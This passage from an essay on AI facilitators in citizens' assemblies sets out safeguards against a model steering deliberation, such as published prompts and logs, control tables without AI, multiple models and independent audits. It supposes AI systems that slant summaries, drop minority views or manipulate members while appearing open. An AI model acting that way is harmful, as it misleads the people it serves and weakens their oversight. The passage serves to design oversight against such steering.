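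These proposals address a real gap, since sponsors nearly always choose the question. But ranking topics by agreement would favour those for which an assembly is least needed. Suppose 92% of people want shorter hospital waiting lists and 55% want a debate on assisted dying. The ranking would put waiting lists first, although an assembly may have more to contribute on assisted dying. The public would gain some power over the agenda, and so would whoever chose the ranking rule. Reber is wary of an "engineers' democracy" that offers better surveys instead of deliberation, and treats political bias in language models as the project's central problem.

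The French experience also suggests that sorting the public's ideas isn't enough. The Convention received about 3,400 contributions through its website, and the committee gave members summaries between sessions. Members hardly used the summaries, mainly because they already had too much to read. An AI summary might have been shorter or better, but somebody would still have had to set aside time for members to discuss it.

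### What each safeguard would catch

Organisers have several ways to limit the control that comes with a model, and each of them detects a different kind of problem.

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing prompts and logs | Slanted instructions, altered words, ideas that the software dropped | Bias from training, effects too small to see in one conversation |
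| Randomly chosen tables without AI | Shifts in opinion that the AI causes | Small shifts, and any bias in the remit or evidence that all tables share |
| Several different models | One model's peculiar habits | Habits that the models have in common |
| Members' power to amend the question and reject drafts | Loaded questions, missing options that members know about | Options that nobody has told them about |
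| Independent audit of results | Patterns across many tables or assemblies | Anything the auditor has no access to |

Publishing the system prompt takes little effort and would expose the crudest steering. Logs are more useful if they also record what the software left out, such as unused candidate statements and documents it found but didn't cite. Members may talk about private matters such as a relative's addiction, so full transcripts can't always be public. Organisers could give them only to an auditor and let each member check their own contributions. Enríquez and colleagues rightly caution that a manipulative system could be completely open about how it works. Publication helps only if somebody reads the material and can demand a change.

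Running some tables without AI is the most direct test of steering, but a single assembly is too small for it. Suppose an assembly has ten tables with an AI facilitator and ten with a human one, and the average change of opinion at each table normally has a standard deviation of 8 points. The difference between the two sets of tables would then have a standard error of 3.6 points, and the test would miss a 5-point effect roughly seven times out of ten. Combining 20 assemblies of that size would reduce the standard error to 0.8 points, small enough to detect that effect reliably. Assemblies on different subjects have no common "for" and "against", so researchers would have to look for a general tendency, such as a pull towards the initial majority. The comparison would also measure only how AI differs from human facilitators, who have their own biases.

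Using several models reduces bias, but less so when the models share biases. If four models each run five of the 20 tables, the typical bias in the illustration falls from 5 points to 2.5 if their biases are unrelated, but only to 4 if their biases have a correlation of 0.5. Some correlation is likely, because developers train their models on similar text. Enríquez and colleagues cite research that found models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and every model tested on DeliberationBank represented minority views less well. Several models may be more useful for checking one another's summaries. If three out of four mention the recovery hostel, a person can ask why the fourth doesn't, but this check won't reveal the omission if all four leave it out.

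Members' power to object is the safeguard with the best record in human-run assemblies. Members used it to add the session on the rights of nature in Ireland and to remove the carbon tax from the French agenda. The French case also shows why members should vote on proposals to add or drop a topic, so that a forceful few can't decide for everyone. Members may also be poor judges of an AI's bias. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although both were equally slanted. If a draft favours the majority, most members may sincerely think it is fair. Organisers should therefore review the losing side's objections separately, and let a minority of members, perhaps a fifth, require a new draft or a human facilitator.

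Members also need a way to learn about options that nobody has offered them. Before the programme is final, organisers could publish the list of themes and experts, invite outside groups to name what is missing, and let members vote on the additions. This requires no AI and would probably have brought nuclear power to the French Convention's attention.

An independent auditor could do all these checks, comparing results across tables, testing the model on recorded discussions and confirming that nobody changed the version partway through. The French Convention had three guarantors in a similar role, who watched over its impartiality and reported after every session. But Giraudet and colleagues saw a guarantor give members a personal opinion on some measures, so auditors need rules of their own. They also need access to the prompts, logs and model version. The sponsor should write that access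 into the contract before the assembly starts, because a vendor will have little reason to grant it once someone has alleged steering.
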